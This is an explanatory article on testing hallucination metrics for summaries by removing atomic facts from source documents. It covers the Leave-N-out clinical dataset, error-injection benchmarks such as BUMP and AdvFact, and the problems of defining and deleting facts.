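# Testing hallucination metrics for summaries by removing facts from the source document

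## What does a faithfulness metric measure, and why must it be tested?

Language models write fluent summaries of news articles, court judgments and conversations between patients and clinicians, but they sometimes include things that the original text doesn't contain, which researchers call hallucinations. Nobody can check every summary by hand, so researchers have built faithfulness metrics, also called hallucination metrics or factual consistency metrics. These automatically compare a summary with the original text and return a number for how well the text supports the summary. Many of these metrics are themselves language models, and they make mistakes too.

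### Sources, summaries and facts

The source is the document or transcript that a summary condenses. Many datasets pair each source with a reference summary, usually written by a person, as an example of a good summary.

In an invented clinic visit, a doctor greets a Mr Hill, who complains of a sore knee, mentions that he has just turned 35, and adds that he takes tablets for high blood pressure. The doctor then writes: "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension." The transcript of the visit is the source, and the doctor's note is the reference summary. The sentence in the note comes from *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025), which splits it into three statements: the patient is 35, the patient is male, and the patient has hypertension. Each is an atomic fact, a statement that carries one piece of information and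 that a reader can check alone. The transcript supports all three, even though nobody says "male" or "hypertension", because support includes what the source implies as well as what it states.

The term became common through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who needed a unit smaller than the sentence. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so a verdict on the whole sentence would have been wrong about part of it. Their score is a simple fraction:

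score = number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ number of atomic facts in the text

An unsupported fact is one that the source neither states nor implies. If Mr Hill had never mentioned his blood pressure, the third statement in the note would be an unsupported fact, and the score would fall from 3/3 to 2/3.

The fraction depends on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact counts equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Equal weighting means that a wrong age lowers the score as much as a wrong diagnosis, which is hard to defend in medicine. It also isn't obvious where one fact ends and the next begins. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt and Dennig (2025) ask for statements that are minimal and independent of one another, but still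 list "what constitutes an atomic fact?" as an open question.

### Support is not the same as truth

Suppose Mr Hill does have hypertension, but no one mentions it during the visit. The note is then true but unfaithful. A note can also be faithful but false, for example if he gets his own age wrong and the clinician writes down what he said.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality by the evidence a reader checks a statement against. A statement is faithful if the source that came with the task supports it, and factual if it agrees with what is known about the world at a given time. Min and colleagues likewise ask whether a chosen source supports a fact, and leave aside whether the fact is "globally" true.

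*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A BBC article describes how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but doesn't give the year of the election. One model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both mention "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, but the article doesn't support it.

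Other cases are less clear because readers have different background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses an article saying that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket will accept this, but others will find no mention of the Masters in the passage. The paper gives a separate label to statements that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the model-written sentences in its dataset fell into this class.

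Whether such additions are a fault depends on what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus on this. Rejecting all unsupported additions seems more sensible for a clinical note, where a later reader will assume that a diagnosis came from the visit. Either way, a faithfulness metric should mark an unsupported fact as unsupported even if it is true.

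### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues also divided unfaithful content by where it comes from. An intrinsic error misrepresents material that is in the source. One model's summary of the Goldsmith article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article mentions Khan only as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. An extrinsic error adds material that the source doesn't contain, such as the year 2016, or the first name "Nigel" that another model gave to Goldsmith. In Mr Hill's case, it would be an intrinsic error to record hypertension when he had said that only his father had it, and an extrinsic error to record it when nobody had mentioned blood pressure at all. (BN and colleagues swap the two definitions when they describe this dataset, so a reader who compares the papers should go by the original.)

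To see how common each kind was, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark the unfaithful words in summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had a summary from each of four models and one from its journalist. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained content that all three annotators marked as unfaithful. Most of this content was extrinsic. For the best model, the annotators unanimously confirmed only about one in ten unfaithful summaries as factually correct.

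The journalists did no better, with unfaithful content in 76.9% of their summaries, nearly all of it extrinsic. This is because the dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, and journalists often put details in the opening that they don't repeat later. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a reference summary is faithful because a person wrote it.

### The families of metric

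The oldest metrics, such as ROUGE and BLEU, measure how many words and short phrases two texts share. These are usually the summary under test and a reference summary, although a researcher can also compare the summary with the source. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) point out that such metrics can miss errors because two summaries can share most of their wording even when only one is correct.

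Most newer metrics check the summary directly against the source, without a reference summary. Entailment metrics, such as SummaC and AlignScore, use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Question-answering metrics, such as QuestEval, generate questions about the content and check whether the summary and the source lead to the same answers. Other metrics extract atomic facts from the summary and try to match each one to the source, as FActScore does with Wikipedia. A researcher can also give both texts to a general-purpose language model and ask for a score or a count of unsupported facts.

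### Why the metrics need a test of their own

All of these methods return a number, and the number alone doesn't reveal whether the method works. Researchers therefore evaluate the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation. An early framework came from Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*. They wrote a metric as a function M(D, S) of a document D and a summary S, and set out five conditions for it:

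- its scores lie between sensible upper and lower bounds
- they follow the level of factuality in the summary
- they do so for different types of error
- the same holds across different kinds of text
- they agree with human judgement

To test the second condition, they put one, two or three errors into reference summaries and found that the average score didn't always fall as the number of errors rose. On one-sentence BBC summaries with errors that didn't involve names or other entities, the average score on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, rose from 9.32 for the original summaries to 9.42 for those with one error and 9.55 for those with three. Choosing summaries by this score would therefore tend to favor the less faithful ones.

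Most meta-evaluations compute how well a metric agrees with the labels of human annotators, who read the source and the summary and decide whether the summary is faithful. Maynez and colleagues measured this agreement with the absolute value of Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The correlation was 0.43 for their entailment metric, 0.20 for ROUGE-1, and 0.04 for their question-answering metric. These metrics are old by now, but the results show how much agreement with annotators can depend on the choice of metric.

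Labels like these are expensive and slow to produce. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour, or about 4 dollars for each short biography, and estimated that checking 6,500 biographies would cost 26,000 dollars. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes for each difficult example, which was only a single statement. Checking a note about a medical visit would probably take much longer, because the transcript is long and the note contains many statements.

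Annotators also disagree, though how much depends on the material. Min and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of atomic facts. Seo and colleagues looked at harder material. From 1,749 examples in 14 existing benchmarks, they used language models to pick out 344 where the official label looked doubtful, and had two people examine each one. In the first round the two agreed on only 52.4% of them. In the end, they judged 159 examples ambiguous and 117 mislabeled, together about 16% of the 1,749. Correcting the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small model built for this kind of checking, from second place to fifth in the ranking.

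Labels can also be biased, which is worse than noise because a larger sample doesn't fix it. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators are more lenient and pass a summary when most of it is supported. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then compared the label for the whole summary with the lowest sentence score (the strict rule) and with the average (the lenient one). On two of their four benchmarks, the average fitted the labels better for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. HaluEval, one of the first two, deserves less weight because Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, not people. The other, AggreFact-Other, is more convincing. All five models judged at least one sentence unfaithful in 40% of its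 summaries labelled "faithful", and when a person checked 28 of these sentences against the sources, 22 were unfaithful.

If annotators do average, a metric that overlooks the occasional error will agree with them better than a strict one, and will rank higher for the wrong reason. High agreement can hide other faults too. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that some metrics' scores changed more after a harmless rewording than after a person corrected an actual mistake.

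Errors to test a metric on are also hard to find, because good models rarely make natural errors, the ones a model makes by itself while summarising. In the dataset of Ding and colleagues, 3% of the sentences by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% of those by GPT-5 were unfaithful, against 32% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The rate can be even lower in clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences of model-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, a researcher who wants a hundred errors has to pay clinicians to read about 6,800 sentences.

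Researchers also can't choose which errors turn up. Belikova and Rykov note that natural errors are closest to actual use, but that their number and form are hard to control and vary from model to model. Versions of the same case that differ only in the number of errors would help test whether a metric can tell one error from four, but models don't produce such sets on request.

A removal test, such as the Leave-N-out dataset that BN and colleagues built from clinical conversations, starts with a source and a reference summary. An editor removes every trace of N of the summary's atomic facts from the source but leaves the summary's wording unchanged. This fixed summary now makes N statements that the source doesn't support. With N = 1, for example, Mr Hill's remark about his tablets might be removed from the transcript while "hypertension" stays in the note. The metric then scores the fixed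 summary against each edited source. If the metric works, its score gets worse as N increases.

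## Why edit the source instead of the summary?

A faithfulness metric compares a summary with its source, so a researcher can create a mismatch by editing either one. Many earlier tests, including those by Gabriel and colleagues, put errors into the summary. A removal test instead removes facts from the source, which avoids some of the problems with editing summaries but introduces others.

### The logic of the test

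Call the fixed summary S, the original source D_0, and a version of the source that lacks N of the summary's facts D_N. A metric M gives each pair a score, M(D_N, S). If higher scores mean more faithful summaries, a sound metric should give

M(D_0, S) > M(D_1, S) > M(D_2, S) > ...

For a score that is simply the share of supported facts, arithmetic also gives the size of the steps. If the summary has K atomic facts and the original source supports them all, then

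M(D_N, S) = (K − N) ÷ K

Mr Hill's note has three facts, so its score should go from 3/3 to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 as the transcript loses his hypertension, his age and his sex. A metric that counts errors should move the other way, by one for each removed fact:

E(D_N, S) = E(D_0, S) + N

E(D_0, S) is the number of unsupported facts in the summary before anyone edits the source. It may be above zero because reference summaries have errors, but it is the same for every version of a document, so it doesn't affect the slope.

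In practice the count will rise by about one for each fact removed, rather than exactly one, because the boundaries between facts aren't always clear. A metric might list "35-year-old male" as one error when the editor removed two facts. BN and colleagues report that their own metrics undercounted hallucinations because the models often failed to split statements into atomic facts. The count can also rise by more than one per fact. If Mr Hill's note also said that he takes blood pressure tablets, an editor who removed every trace of his hypertension would leave two statements without support.

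BN and colleagues require only that the score moves steadily in one direction as N increases. This is reasonable, because most metrics don't score in units of facts. But the requirement is too strict for metrics that give a yes-or-no result or score a summary by its worst sentence, because their scores can correctly drop at N = 1 and stay there. The test therefore suits metrics meant to measure how much of a summary lacks support.

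### What the fixed summary rules out

A metric's score may depend on a summary's length, style or fluency as well as its faithfulness. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of most metrics by adding sentences without any content to the summaries. It is therefore hard to know why one summary scored higher than another. A removal test takes facts out of the source and leaves the summary unchanged, so the summary's length, style and fluency can't explain a change in the score.

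A metric that ignores the source can't pass the test either. Its score depends on S alone, so it stays the same for every N. Something close to this has happened in fact-checking, where a model judges a short claim against a passage of evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on only the claims from FEVER, a large dataset of claims written from Wikipedia. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time without any evidence, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label.

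Many of the claims could be classified from their wording alone. People had often made a true claim false by adding a negation, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training claims were in claims that the evidence refuted. Schuster and colleagues therefore built a test in which each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a classifier that reads only the claim can do no better than chance. The accuracy of a leading system that did read the evidence fell from 81.8% to 58.7% on this test.

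A removal test has the same protection, because it pairs the same summary with sources that do and don't support it. Editing the summary can leave traces like those in FEVER. In *LongNovel* (2026), for example, a language model changes one sentence of a summary from positive to negative, or vice versa, and leaves the rest unchanged. Some of the altered summaries will contain a "not" that the originals lack.

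A metric must also respond to small changes in its input. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual revision and had people write claims that only one of the two versions supports. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence changed. Adding the new examples to its training raised this to 86%. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes similar training data made by deletion. The researchers remove one sentence at a time from a passage, then check which facts in an unchanged claim still follow from the remaining sentences.

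### The cost is a source that varies

Ideally, D_N would differ from D_0 only in the N missing facts. But an editor can't take a fact out of a conversation without changing its words. The transcript may get shorter, an answer may lose its question, and a rewritten passage may sound less natural than the original. The change in score therefore has two parts:

change in score = effect of the missing facts + effect of the other changes to the source

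Removing more facts usually takes more editing, so the second part can grow with N too. A metric that only penalizes clumsy transcripts could then appear to track the missing facts.

Shortening the source can also hide the effect of removing facts. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, found that FactCC, an entailment metric, sometimes missed evidence because it cut off long documents after 512 word pieces. If an editor shortens a transcript, evidence from beyond that limit may move inside it, and the score may rise even though facts have been removed. One control is a harmless edit, which rewords the source to a similar extent but keeps all the relevant facts.

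In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) limited unwanted changes by leaving each claim as it was and editing only the evidence. They deleted whole sentences or optional parts of sentences, such as dates, adjectives and subordinate clauses, so that the remaining text was still grammatical. They did not replace words, because a new word might itself affect a model's verdict.

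Human annotators then judged 3,000 of these shortened texts. Three fact-checking models had all classified the remaining evidence as sufficient in 1,000 of them, but the annotators judged it insufficient in 430 of those. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on information learned in training. Removing evidence is a good way to expose this fault because the claim may well be true even though the text no longer supports it.

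Deleting a fact is harder in a clinical conversation, where a symptom may come up in a question, an answer and the doctor's closing remarks. BN and colleagues have a language model rewrite the transcript so that it still flows. This probably produces more natural text than cutting out phrases, but it gives less control over what else changes.

### Putting errors into the summary

The equation has the same form for summary editing, except that the unwanted effects come from changes to the summary. A good editor can keep these effects small by changing only one word, but the main advantage of summary editing is that the editor can choose the type of error.

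Chen and colleagues used this to build AdvFact, a collection of 24 test sets. They first examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes to see what had caused them. Then they wrote rules for four kinds of edit and applied each to six sets of statements: sentences from the source articles, reference summaries, and four sets of model-written summaries. The edits were:

- replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite
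- changing a number or date
- changing a name
- cutting out a clause or phrase

Some of the edits keep the statement faithful, such as changing "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah" or "in October 2002" to "before May, 2003". The cuts to the summary are all meant to be harmless, since a summary may leave out details. A removal test can't check whether a metric tolerates such changes, because it never changes the summary.

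Swapping in opposites caused some of the largest drops. An entailment model based on RoBERTa, an older language model, classified 92.9% of the unedited source sentences correctly, but only 12.4% after the swap. FactCC's accuracy on reference summaries rose from 40.6% to 63.2% after the same edit, because it had wrongly rejected many heavily paraphrased summaries, and rejecting them became correct once the edit made them false. FEQA, a question-answering metric, classified 91.6% of model-written summaries of BBC articles correctly, but accepted only about 4% of the harmlessly shortened ones. A metric that rejects nearly everything can appear very accurate on a set of errors, but its score would hardly change in a removal test.

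Automatic rules also produce some strange sentences, such as an AdvFact example in which children decorate eggs on the south lawn of the "black house". A metric could give this a low score without using the article. When Chen and colleagues had people check 50 examples of each kind of edit, about 85% were grammatical and over 90% had the right label. That is good for an automatic method, but a metric could still give some edits low scores because of bad grammar.

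In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people write the errors instead. Their dataset has 889 pairs of news summaries, each a reference summary and a copy with one small error. For 693 pairs, the researchers asked for a particular type of error, such as a wrong action, a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. For the other 196, the writers could introduce any single error.

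When writers were free to choose what to change in a summary, some of their changes were subtle. One article describes thieves who got into a vault through an elevator shaft shared by several businesses. When a writer changed "communal elevator shaft" to "communal staircase", nine of the twelve metrics scored the altered summary lower. When another writer changed "communal" to "private", only four did.

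Ma and colleagues measured consistency, which is the share of pairs in which the altered summary gets the lower score. They also measured ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary outscores a randomly chosen unfaithful one, even if they are about different articles. On the 693 pairs with assigned error types, BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, had the best consistency at 91.9%, but its ROC AUC was only 60.1%, where 50% is chance. So a metric can rank two versions of the same summary well and still have no score below which summaries are usually unfaithful. A removal test similarly compares versions of one document, so a good result wouldn't provide such a threshold either.

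CoCo came second on consistency, at 90.8%, and is interesting here because it uses source removal as a metric. *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021) defines it as an average, over selected words of the summary, of

Pr(word | full source, preceding words) − Pr(word | masked source, preceding words)

The masked source hides the passages relevant to those words. If hiding them makes the word "knee" much less probable, the source probably supported it. If the source never mentioned a knee, there is little to hide, so the word's probability should change little.

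BUMP compares summaries with and without one added error, so it can't show how a metric responds as errors accumulate. Summary editing in general can, however. For example, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) corrupts answers to questions in four increasing steps. The better argument for removing facts from the source is that a person wrote the unsupported sentence in good faith, as part of an ordinary summary, so its wording shows no sign of tampering.

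### Contradicted or only unsupported

The two methods also tend to produce different errors. Suppose Mr Hill says that he has come about his sore knee, and the note gives the reason for the visit as "knee pain". An editor could create a mismatch in three ways:

| Edit | Reason for visit in the source | Reason for visit in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the summary | Knee pain | Hip pain | Contradiction |
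| Remove the fact from the source | None given | Knee pain | Unsupported statement |
| Replace the fact in the source | Hip pain | Knee pain | Contradiction |

After a clean removal, the transcript no longer shows whether Mr Hill's knee hurts. A removal test therefore covers only statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. It can't show whether a metric would detect contradictions, such as a note that names the wrong knee or says that a patient takes a drug he has stopped taking.

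Replacing facts in the source can create contradictions, and N then covers more than one kind of error. BN and colleagues write of removing facts, but the caption to their knee-pain example says that the references to the pain are "seamlessly replaced". Replacing them with vague words such as "the problem" still amounts to removal, but substituting another complaint makes the summary contradict the source. Careless deletion can also create a contradiction. If the doctor asks "Any pain?" and the rewritten answer is "No", the transcript denies what the note says. Atanasova and colleagues designed their deletions to avoid such reversals.

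Editing the summary can produce both kinds of error, because an editor can add a claim as well as change one. In 2022, Atanasova and colleagues considered it hard to insert new information into a claim automatically without spoiling its grammar or meaning. Language models have since made this much easier. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives two short prompts for GPT-4o, one to add a sentence of invented information and one to rewrite a sentence so that it contradicts the original. However, adding a sentence makes the text longer, and removing facts from the source avoids this.

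Removing facts from the source doesn't test for contradictions, which matters more if contradictions are common. *MiniCheck* doesn't treat them as a separate class because they are rare in its benchmark, which combines ten datasets of mostly model-written statements. Maynez and colleagues likewise found that most unfaithful content in news summaries was extrinsic, meaning it added information that wasn't in the source. But even a rare contradiction can be serious in a medical note, and contradictions may be harder for metrics to detect.

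BUMP offers some evidence of this. Almost all the metrics it tested did worse on intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the article, than on extrinsic ones. In the summary pairs with assigned error types, the consistency of ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of adjacent words, was 57.1% on intrinsic errors and 77.7% on extrinsic ones. The comparison is imperfect because BUMP's extrinsic errors can also contradict the article, as the staircase did. Still, a metric that checks for matching words may detect that "knee" has been removed from a transcript but miss a note that says "left knee" when the patient mentioned both knees and complained about the right one.

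### Letting a model write a new summary

A researcher could also remove the facts and then ask a model to summarise what is left. The metric would score M(D_N, S_N), where S_N is a new summary of source version D_N. Any errors would then occur naturally, and the test would be closer to how people use these systems.

But N would no longer be the number of errors. If Mr Hill never mentions his blood pressure, a good model leaves hypertension out of the new summary, which is then as faithful as the old one. If a model invented each missing fact with a probability of 2%, removing five facts would add an average of only 0.1 errors per summary. A perfect metric would give nearly the same score at every N, so it would appear to fail the test.

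When a removed fact reappears in the summary, the reason may be unclear. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with questions instead of summaries. The researchers delete a fact from a database that the model consults, then ask the model about it. If the model still answers correctly with the database switched off, it may have memorised the fact in training. If it answers correctly only with the database on, it may have inferred the answer from related entries. A model is unlikely to have memorised the details of a private clinic visit, but it could infer hypertension from the name of a drug that the editor overlooked. The summary would then be correct, because the edited source would still contain evidence of the fact.

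The new summaries would also differ in length, wording and choice of facts, all of which stay the same when the summary is fixed. Someone would have to read each one to count its errors. BN and colleagues had to do this for a separate set of model-written summaries, in which clinical experts labelled every statement. Summarising the reduced source again is therefore more useful for measuring how often a model invents facts to fill gaps than for testing a metric.

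## How are the facts chosen and removed?

BN and colleagues built Leave-N-out from an existing collection of clinical conversations and notes. For each pair of transcript and note, they took four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, split the note into atomic facts.
2. They selected N of these facts that were "orthogonal", which presumably means that the facts don't overlap.
3. A language model rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of the selected facts.
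4. They assigned each fact to one of seven categories.

The note stayed as it was, and people corrected the edited transcripts. The resulting dataset has 570 transcripts.

BN and colleagues don't give the range of N, the prompts, or the way they judged whether facts were orthogonal, so another team couldn't rebuild the dataset exactly. The range also matters for interpreting the results, because it is much easier to tell a note with no unsupported facts from one with 20 than from one with two.

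### The conversations and notes

The transcripts and notes come from ACI-Bench, a public dataset of 207 role-played visits originally created for marketing demonstrations (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023). Real visits are hard to share because of patient confidentiality. In the training set, the average transcript has about 1,300 words and punctuation marks in 56 turns, and the average note has about 480 in 48 sentences. If BN and colleagues used all 207 visits, they have fewer than three transcripts per visit on average.

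ACI-Bench has three kinds of visit. In one, a doctor and a volunteer improvise a natural conversation from a list of symptoms. In another, the doctor also describes the patient to a scribe beforehand and dictates findings afterwards, so a diagnosis can come up before, during and after the conversation. In the third, the doctor gives commands to a virtual assistant, such as "Hey Dragon show me the diabetes labs". An editor removing the patient's diabetes from the transcript has to change that command as well.

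Searching the transcript for the note's own words would miss many mentions of a fact. In 20 of the visits, Yim and colleagues linked each sentence of the note to the transcript passages it came from. On average, only 12% of the distinct words in a linked pair appeared in both the sentence and the passage. They also traced 43% of the note sentences to a question and its answer, compared with 15% in a sample of 163 real visits. An answer like "yes, for years" is unclear without the question, so the editor has to deal with both turns.

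The original notes contained some details that the conversations didn't support. An automatic system drafted the notes, experts rewrote them, and the creators added invented details, such as vital signs, to make them look realistic. Four annotators later marked unsupported text, and a program deleted it. But the annotators left some unsupported details where deletion would have damaged the note, including patients' names, units of measurement, and "type II" after "diabetes".

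Leftovers like these don't affect the slope of an error count, but they can distort the test if the editor selects one for removal. If the editor selects "the diabetes is type II", for example, there is nothing in the transcript to remove. N goes up by one while the source stays the same, so a perfect metric appears to have missed an error. The editor should therefore choose only facts that the original source supports.

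### A worked example

The table shows an editor removing three facts, one at a time, from a short version of Mr Hill's visit. All three facts appear in his note ("Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension").

| N | Facts removed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "Good morning, Mr Hill. What brings you in?" "My knee. I turned 35 on Saturday, went for a run, and it's been sore since." "Any other conditions?" "High blood pressure. I take lisinopril for it." |
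| 1 | Hypertension | "Good morning, Mr Hill. What brings you in?" "My knee. I turned 35 on Saturday, went for a run, and it's been sore since." |
| 2 | Hypertension, age | "Good morning, Mr Hill. What brings you in?" "My knee. I went for a run on Saturday, and it's been sore since." |
| 3 | Hypertension, age, sex | "Good morning. What brings you in?" "My knee. I went for a run on Saturday, and it's been sore since." |

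Even here, the editor has to delete more than the matching words. The editor removes the question about other conditions along with its answer, and removes "Mr" because it is the only evidence of the patient's sex. In a full transcript, the editor would also have to remove any mention of a prostate exam.

Suppose the editor removes "high blood pressure" but keeps Mr Hill's line, "I take lisinopril every morning." Lisinopril is mainly a blood pressure drug, so a clinician reading the transcript would probably still conclude that he has high blood pressure, although doctors also prescribe it for heart failure. The editor has recorded N = 1, but whether the note now contains an unsupported fact depends on how strictly one reads "implies".

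This kind of leak is worse than random noise because it penalizes the better metrics. A metric that links the drug to hypertension may rate "hypertension" as supported, which the test will count as a miss, while a metric without medical knowledge will rate it as unsupported and be marked correct.

An editor can also remove too much. Deleting Mr Hill's entire first answer would remove both his age and his sore knee from the source. If the note mentioned the knee, it would have one more unsupported fact than N indicates.

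### What counts as one fact?

N is only as meaningful as the list of facts behind it. Schmidt and Dennig ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". Their team wrote detailed guidelines for such cases, but the human and language-model annotators who applied them to German administrative documents still often disagreed. They differed most on how finely to split statements joined by "and" or "if", and on whether to repeat the context in each fact. It is often hard to keep a fact short and still have it make sense without its neighbors. Only three documents had two human annotators, so there is little evidence about disagreement between people.

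*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One existing system keeps it as a single fact, while another splits it into three: the population, the year of the figure, and the exclusion of overseas departments. If an editor removed the whole sentence from a source, N would be 1 under the first system and 3 under the second.

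Repeated context can also inflate the count. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. Their method can attach "played for Corinthians" to each trophy, producing four units for three pieces of information. They solve this by counting repeated units once. A removal test needs the same step, because an editor can't remove one copy of a fact and keep the other.

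Clinical notes are even harder to split into facts because they contain abbreviations and dense, ungrammatical phrases. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98, and Llama 3 8B 0.60. A 48-sentence note would have about 74 facts at the highest rate and 29 at the lowest. Removing five facts should then lower the share of supported facts by about 7 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second.

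Llama 3 often skipped sentences entirely, so some of this gap comes from omission rather than coarser splitting. Clinicians who reviewed the splits of 20 notes found that GPT-4o's facts were all correct and 88% of them were atomic, but only one in 20 of the splits they reviewed captured everything in the note. These models are from about the same period as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lists behind Leave-N-out may have had similar omissions.

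An incomplete list of facts does less harm in a removal test than in a metric like FActScore, because the editor needs only N good facts, not all of them. The danger is that the editor accidentally removes an unlisted fact and nobody notices. Splitting the text into facts unevenly also does limited harm within one document. If each version loses everything the previous one lost plus something more, the versions are in the right order however someone counts the facts. Comparing N = 3 in one note with N = 3 in another is much less safe, because three facts in one note may contain more information than three in the other.

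### Facts that depend on one another

The clinicians in the study by Munnangi and colleagues also judged 88% of GPT-4o's facts "independent", meaning that a reader could understand each fact by itself. "He takes it daily" would not qualify because it doesn't name the drug. A removal test needs a stronger form of independence, in which the source still supports the other facts after one is removed.

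Suppose that Mr Hill's note also contains the fact "takes lisinopril for hypertension". A source that supports this fact also supports "has hypertension", so an editor can't remove the hypertension without removing the reason for the drug too. The reverse is possible, because the transcript can keep the diagnosis and lose the drug. In general, for a set R of facts that an editor chooses to remove,

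unsupported facts ≥ number of facts in the summary that imply at least one fact in R

Every fact implies itself, so the right-hand side is at least N. It equals N only if no fact outside R implies a fact in R. For example, it is 1 when R = {takes lisinopril for hypertension} but 2 when R = {has hypertension}, because taking lisinopril for hypertension implies having hypertension. It is therefore safer to remove the most specific facts, or to count every fact removed along with a general one.

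Several facts can also jointly support another fact. For example, the symptoms and a test result may imply a diagnosis that the doctor never names. If the editor removes the test result, the diagnosis in the note may also become unsupported. If the editor tries to remove the diagnosis instead, the remaining findings may still imply it.

Dependence like this is common in medical writing. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,755 atomic claims that physicians had already labelled true or false, taken from answers to medical questions. Annotators grouped claims that a reader should check together into 2,524 "snippets", of which 1,554 contained more than one claim. Many of these were lists of properties, such as the features of a disease, but 546 were causal or conditional chains, or conclusions together with their premises. These two patterns made up about a quarter of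 the snippets (366 of 1,433) from answers to exam-style questions about a particular patient.

The answers aren't visit notes, so the exact share may not carry over. But the doctor's assessment in a note has much the same structure, in which findings lead to a diagnosis and the diagnosis leads to a treatment. Iqbal and colleagues use their groups to check related claims together. A removal test could use the same groups by taking at most one fact from each, then checking what else its removal affects. This would give other teams a definition of "orthogonal" they could apply, though not a fully objective one, since annotators' groupings agreed well but not perfectly, with an average score of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance.

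### Deletion, neutral rewriting and replacement

The editor can remove the chosen facts in several ways. In Mr Hill's visit, the doctor asks him about other conditions, and he answers, "High blood pressure. I take lisinopril for it."

| Operation | The edited exchange | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Question and answer both disappear | The source gets shorter, and later remarks may refer to something that is gone |
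| Neutral rewriting | "Any other conditions?" "Nothing I'd like to discuss today." | The new wording may hint at the fact or deny it |
| Replacement by another fact | "Any other conditions?" "Asthma. I use an inhaler for it." | The source gains a fact that the note lacks, and may now contradict the note |

Deletion is the easiest to interpret because everything in the new source was also in the old one. Neutral rewriting keeps the length and flow of the conversation, but someone has to write text that neither supports nor contradicts the note. The more natural answer, "No, nothing", would contradict the note.

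Replacing a fact is riskier, and how much riskier depends on the fact. A patient has only one age, so changing 35 to 52 always contradicts the note. But he can have both asthma and hypertension, so changing his answer from hypertension to asthma doesn't strictly rule out hypertension. Most readers would still assume that he had given the doctor a full answer and conclude that his blood pressure was fine.

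The language model that edited the Leave-N-out transcripts may have mixed these operations within one transcript. Recording which operation the model used for each fact would help researchers study contradictions and missing support separately.

### What happens when researchers only delete

The most careful study of deletion comes from fact-checking. Atanasova and colleagues deleted sentences and optional phrases from the evidence for a claim. They used three datasets based on Wikipedia: FEVER, VitaminC, and HoVer. Claims in HoVer require evidence from several articles.

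The researchers used programs that label parts of speech and sentence structure to find phrases they could delete without spoiling the grammar. They removed seven kinds: prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, parts of dates, and nouns, adjectives, adverbs or numbers that modify another word. For example, they might delete the day, the day and month, or the year from a full date.

For each case, three annotators then decided whether the remaining evidence was still enough to judge the claim without outside knowledge. If it was, they also recorded whether the deleted text was irrelevant to the claim or repeated in the remaining text. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The resulting dataset is called SufficientFacts.

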